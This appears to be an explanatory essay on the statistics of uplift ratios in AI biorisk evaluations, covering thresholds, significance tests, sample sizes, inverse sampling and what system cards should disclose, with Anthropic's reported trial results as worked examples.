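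Averaging the logarithms of the ratios reduces the influence of extreme values and gives a typical ratio of 2.36 in the example. Inverting every ratio inverts this result, which is not true of an ordinary average. The ten ratios average 2.76, but their inverses average 0.47, which corresponds to an uplift of 2.11. The logarithm of a ratio is also undefined when the baseline is zero. An evaluator who cares about the hardest tasks would do better to report the counts for those tasks separately, or to choose the tasks in advance and divide one arm's average by the other's within that group.

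## How should an evaluation be planned and judged when a decision turns on the ratio?

To base a decision on an uplift ratio, a developer needs a threshold and a trial precise enough to show which side of it the true ratio is on. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gave two thresholds for its bioweapons planning trial. A ratio of 5 or more would indicate significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would indicate acceptable risk. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53. Anthropic considered this too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and applied them as a precaution.

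### Thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Few developers have published anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. The list is not a full history, because *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) mentions an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3. Ho and Berg also found that Anthropic stood out among eight developers, partly because it stated concrete thresholds. Amazon's threshold, described earlier, was for a difference in scores rather than a ratio.

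| Model and date | Task | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons plans by novices | Ratio up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Virus protocols by biologists with PhDs | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | 1.97 and 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Virus protocols | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 |
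| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Virus protocols | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 |

By 2026, Anthropic had dropped its ratio threshold for virus protocols. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, it kept only the count of critical failures, each of which would probably ruin the protocol, and made that threshold harder to reach. It said the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they use a protocol in a laboratory. The same card reports a ratio of about 2 in a separate trial with 20 biologists, but the criterion there was that the groups differ significantly and at least some participants fully succeed.

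The change affected how Anthropic classified a later result. Anthropic reports that people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have crossed the old threshold of 4.5 but is far from the new one of 1.8. In a rough calculation that treats the 18 possible failures as equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 would leave 0.6% of protocols with no critical failures (0.75¹⁸), and an average of 1.8 would leave 15% (0.9¹⁸). A model might therefore not reach the new threshold until 15% of protocols had no critical failures, which seems late for a warning sign. Anthropic counters that even a perfect protocol is hard to carry out.

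Later cards rely more on expert judgement. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Small samples are a problem here too. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0.

AI research still has a ratio criterion. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and the Mythos 5.1 card repeats this test. The denominator is the pace without AI's contribution, which nobody can observe directly. An earlier criterion, for Claude Opus 4.5, required the median estimate of the productivity boost in a staff survey to be below threefold. The 18 respondents gave a median improvement of 100%, or twofold, but a mean of 220%, or 3.2-fold, so the result passed only because the criterion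 used the median.

### Why an estimate below the threshold is not enough

If a model's true ratio is exactly at the threshold, roughly half of all trials will produce an estimate below it. A rule that clears every model with an estimate below the threshold would therefore clear this model about half the time, however large the trial.

The Claude Opus 4.5 ratio of 1.97 was extremely close to 2. The model group's average score was 0.668, which implies a baseline average of 0.339. A baseline average of 0.334 would have brought the ratio to 2. The baseline group had 11 people, so this would have happened if one of them had scored about six percentage points lower. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, as they may have had in the Claude Opus 4 trial, the 95% log interval would be 1.52 to 2.55.

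Ruling out that a model has reached a threshold ratio usually requires the upper limit of the interval to be below the threshold, and showing that the model has crossed it requires the lower limit to be above it. If the interval includes the threshold, the trial is inconclusive, and the developer needs a rule for that case. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic followed a cautious rule of applying the safeguards when it could not rule out the need for them.

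The precision a trial needs depends on how far the true ratio is from the threshold. For an 80% chance of ruling out a threshold θ with a one-sided 5% test, the relative standard error of the ratio must be at most about

c = ln(θ/R)/2.49,

where R is the true ratio and 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 (for the 5% test) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). If Claude Sonnet 4's true ratio was the reported 1.70, ruling out 2.8 required a relative standard error of 0.20. With nine people per group, and if the card's "±" is a standard deviation, the trial achieved 0.19. For a true ratio of 2.53, the requirement is 0.04, which would take about 190 people per group. The same design was thus adequate for one model and far too small for the other.

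### A test without division

If the true ratio is below θ, the true model rate is below θ times the true baseline rate. An evaluator can test this directly by checking whether X − θY is significantly below zero. Multiplying Y by θ multiplies its variance by θ², so for independent arms the test statistic is

z = (X − θY) / √(X(1 − X)/nX + θ²Y(1 − Y)/nY).

A value below −1.645 rules out θ at the one-sided 5% level. Fieller's interval is based on this statistic, which is used here for a single ratio chosen in advance.

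In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with the model and 5 of 76 without it passed the three core tasks. A test for a doubling uses θ = 2.

- Difference: 0.0519 − 2 × 0.0658 = −0.0796.
- Variance: 0.00064 + 4 × 0.00081 = 0.00387, which gives a standard error of 0.0622.
- Result: z = −0.0796/0.0622 = −1.28, with a one-sided P value of 0.10.

The trial therefore does not rule out a doubling, and neither does its published interval. For grades, the calculation uses the variance of each average instead of the variance of each success rate. The table is based on the assumptions that Anthropic's trial had nine people per group and that "±" means a standard deviation.

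| Result | Ratio tested (θ) | X − θY, percentage points | z | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory core tasks | 2 | −8 | −1.28 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.8 | −7 | −0.54 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | −62 | −2.8 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 | −28 | −2.2 | Yes |

On these assumptions, the trial supports Anthropic's conclusions that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern and that the result for Claude Opus 4 was unclear.

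This normal test is weak when there are few successes, because it calculates the variance from the observed rates. A score test instead uses the rates that best fit the data if the ratio is exactly 2, here 3.9% and 7.8%, which changes z from −1.28 to −1.48. Neither test rules out a doubling, but the score test rules out ratios above about 2.2, compared with about 3.0 for the normal test.

The normal test fails when nobody in the baseline arm succeeds. With five successes out of ten against none out of ten, Y and its estimated variance are both zero. The statistic is then 3.2 for every θ, so the test would appear to show that the ratio is above any number, however large. Evaluators should use a score test or an exact calculation for counts this small.

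### Choosing the size of the baseline arm

The formula for the relative standard error of a success rate also gives the number of baseline trials needed for a chosen precision. Solving it for n gives

n = (1 − p)/(p·cY²).

| True baseline rate | cY = 0.3 | cY = 0.2 | cY = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 2,475 | 9,900 |
| 5% | 211 | 475 | 1,900 |
| 25% | 33 | 75 | 300 |
| 50% | 11 | 25 | 100 |

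The last column meets Cochran's condition, which automated runs can realistically do but studies with people rarely can. At the 6.6% baseline rate of the laboratory trial's core tasks, meeting the condition would take about 1,420 people in the baseline arm instead of 76. If each attended as many sessions as the actual participants, that arm alone would need more than 200,000 hours.

The calculation depends heavily on the baseline rate p, which evaluators have to guess. Hong and colleagues assumed a rate of 18.8%, but at the rate they observed, the same precision requires 3.3 times as many people. Evaluators can plan cautiously by using the lowest plausible baseline rate, or by running a small pilot to find tasks that are neither too easy nor nearly impossible.

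If the goal is to rule out a threshold, the required size per arm follows from the test of X − θY:

n = 2.49² × [pX(1 − pX) + θ²pY(1 − pY)] / (pX − θpY)².

If the model made no difference and both true rates were 6.6%, a trial would need about 440 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. The actual trial had only about a 25% to 35% chance, depending on the test. It was therefore likely to fail to rule out a doubling, as it did, even if the model was useless.

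### Splitting trials between the arms

Researchers usually make the two arms equal, but a ratio is more precise with extra trials in the arm with the lower success rate. Write k for (1 − p)/p. The squared relative standard error of the ratio is then kX/nX + kY/nY. Moving one trial from the model arm to the baseline arm increases the first term by about kX/nX² and reduces the second by about kY/nY². The split is best when these two changes are equal, which happens when

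nY/nX = √(kY/kX).

With rates of 5% in the baseline arm and 20% in the model arm, kY is 19 and kX is 4. The best split is √(19/4), or about 2.2 baseline trials per model trial. This split needs 12% fewer trials in total than an equal split to reach the same precision. The gain is modest, so an equal split is a reasonable choice when the rates are very uncertain.

When grades have the same spread in both arms, the best number of baseline participants per model participant equals the uplift ratio. If a trial compares m models of similar strength with one baseline group, the best number of baseline participants per participant in each model arm is √m times the uplift ratio. If a model participant costs four times as much as a baseline participant, the best number doubles.

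Some of Anthropic's trials did the opposite and put more people in the model arm. The chemistry trial for Claude Mythos 5 had seven people with the model and three without. If it had measured pass rates of 50% with the model and 25% without, that split would have given the ratio a variance 43% higher than five people in each arm. The April 2026 trial of virus protocols had ten and twelve people in its two model groups and six in the baseline group. A larger model arm lets evaluators watch more people use the model, which helps them find its strengths and mistakes, but it makes the ratio less precise.

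### Running a baseline until it succeeds

If evaluators fix the number of trials, the number of baseline successes is left to chance. With inverse sampling, which J. B. S. Haldane described in 1945, they instead choose a number of successes, r, and run trials until they reach it. If this takes T trials, T/r estimates 1/p, where p is the baseline success rate. Multiplying the success rate in the other condition by this estimate gives the uplift ratio.

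The estimate is unbiased. The number of trials up to and including the next success averages 1/p and has a variance of (1 − p)/p². T is the sum of r such waiting times, so T/r also averages 1/p, with a variance of (1 − p)/(r·p²). Its relative standard error is therefore

√((1 − p)/r).

This is at most 1/√r, whatever the baseline rate is. With r = 100, it is never above 0.1.

The uplift estimate becomes X × T/r, a product of two unbiased estimates. If the arms are independent, its mean is exactly R and its variance is exactly R²(cX² + cY² + cX²cY²), where cY is now √((1 − p)/r). No Taylor approximation is necessary, and the baseline estimate can never be zero.

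Suppose an older model reaches its 20th success on run 380, and a new model succeeds in 40 of 200 runs. The uplift estimate is 0.20 × 380/20 = 3.8. The relative standard errors are about 0.14 for the new model and 0.22 for the baseline, which gives a 95% log interval of 2.3 to 6.3.

Inverse sampling keeps the intended precision when the true rate is lower than expected, but it does not save trials on average. If the true rate is 5%, reaching 20 successes takes 400 runs on average, and a fixed 400 runs would be about as precise. If the rate is really 1%, a fixed 400 runs would yield about four successes, while inverse sampling would continue for about 2,000 runs to reach 20.

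Sampling until the baseline reaches a set number of successes works well for automated baselines, because each run costs little and finishes before the next decision to continue, but it works poorly for recruited people. Hong and colleagues' participants worked in parallel for eight weeks, so the researchers could not have waited for one person's result before recruiting the next. At a 6.6% success rate, reaching 20 baseline successes would have taken about 300 people on average, and the budget would have had no fixed limit. Recruiting in rounds would also require randomly assigning people to both arms in every round, since the participants and the available models could change.

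An automated baseline still needs a maximum number of runs, in case the older model cannot do the task at all. If all n runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n, or 0.15% after 2,000 runs. The guaranteed precision applies only to the tasks the evaluators ran.

### Ratios, differences and absolute standards

The strongest reason to keep the ratio is that it may carry over from a simplified trial to the real world when the success rates do not. Suppose a model raises the share of workable plans from 25% to 50%, but only one workable plan in a hundred would succeed in practice. The overall success rates would then be 0.25% and 0.5%, so the difference would shrink from 25 percentage points to 0.25, while the ratio would still be 2. Someone with a separate estimate of the risk without AI could multiply it by this ratio to estimate the risk with AI.

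This works only if the later obstacles stop the same share of people in both arms. The real ratio is higher if the model also helps with those obstacles, and lower if the people it helps to produce a plan are less able to carry it out. In its Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world and that it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

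The difference in success rates relates more directly to harm than the ratio does, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional successes. It also stays informative when the baseline is close to zero. In the laboratory trial, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the difference on the core tasks is an increase of six or seven percentage points, depending on the method. Many readers would find this limit more useful than an upper limit on the ratio.

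Ratio thresholds can also be impossible to reach if scores are capped, however dangerous the model is. Ho and Berg point out that five times the 25% baseline in the Claude Opus 4 trial is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a difference in scores, since 25% plus 80 points is 105%.

An absolute standard, such as fewer than 1.8 critical failures, doesn't need a denominator. But it doesn't distinguish the model's contribution from the effects of participants' skill or the time they had. Participants using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures in three days, while those using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in four days. An average can also hide the best results, and for a catastrophic risk, one protocol without critical failures may matter more than a slightly better average.

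When few people finish a task, measuring partial progress provides more data. Hong and colleagues found that participants with the model succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts, but found no significant time difference on the other tasks. They argue that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible, but a model can speed up early steps without removing the obstacle that stops most people, so a threshold for partial progress needs evidence that progress predicts completion.

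When the baseline is near zero, the two success rates and their difference are a better basis for a decision than the ratio. A ratio threshold is reasonable when the baseline arm has enough successes and the developer has a credible estimate of the real-world risk that the ratio would multiply. Before the trial, evaluators should check that any threshold is reachable from the expected baseline. They can also require two conditions, such as at least a doubling and an increase of at least five percentage points, so that a tiny absolute change does not trigger a response.

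### What a report should disclose

A reader can recompute the uncertainty of most uplift ratios from a few numbers.

| Type of trial | Numbers to publish |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Successes and group size in each arm |
| Graded work | Average, standard deviation between people and group size in each arm, or preferably every grade |
| Same tasks or people in both arms | Both results for each task or person |
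| Repeated runs | Successes and runs for each task |
| Runs until r successes | r, the total number of runs and any maximum |

The report should also state the threshold and when the developer set it, the test and confidence level, and any exclusions, added constants or changes to the grading. McCaslin and colleagues ask for much of this in their STREAM standard, including which results would count against the developer's conclusions. Group sizes and standard deviations would not help an attacker, so secrecy is a weak reason to omit them.

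Anthropic's virus protocol trial shows why the underlying numbers matter. The November 2025 card gives the group using Claude Opus 4.5 an average score of 0.668, but the February 2026 card gives it 0.61. If the baseline average stayed at 0.339, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.80. If the baseline average also changed, the ratio could be above or below 2. Individual grades for both groups would let a reader calculate the ratio.
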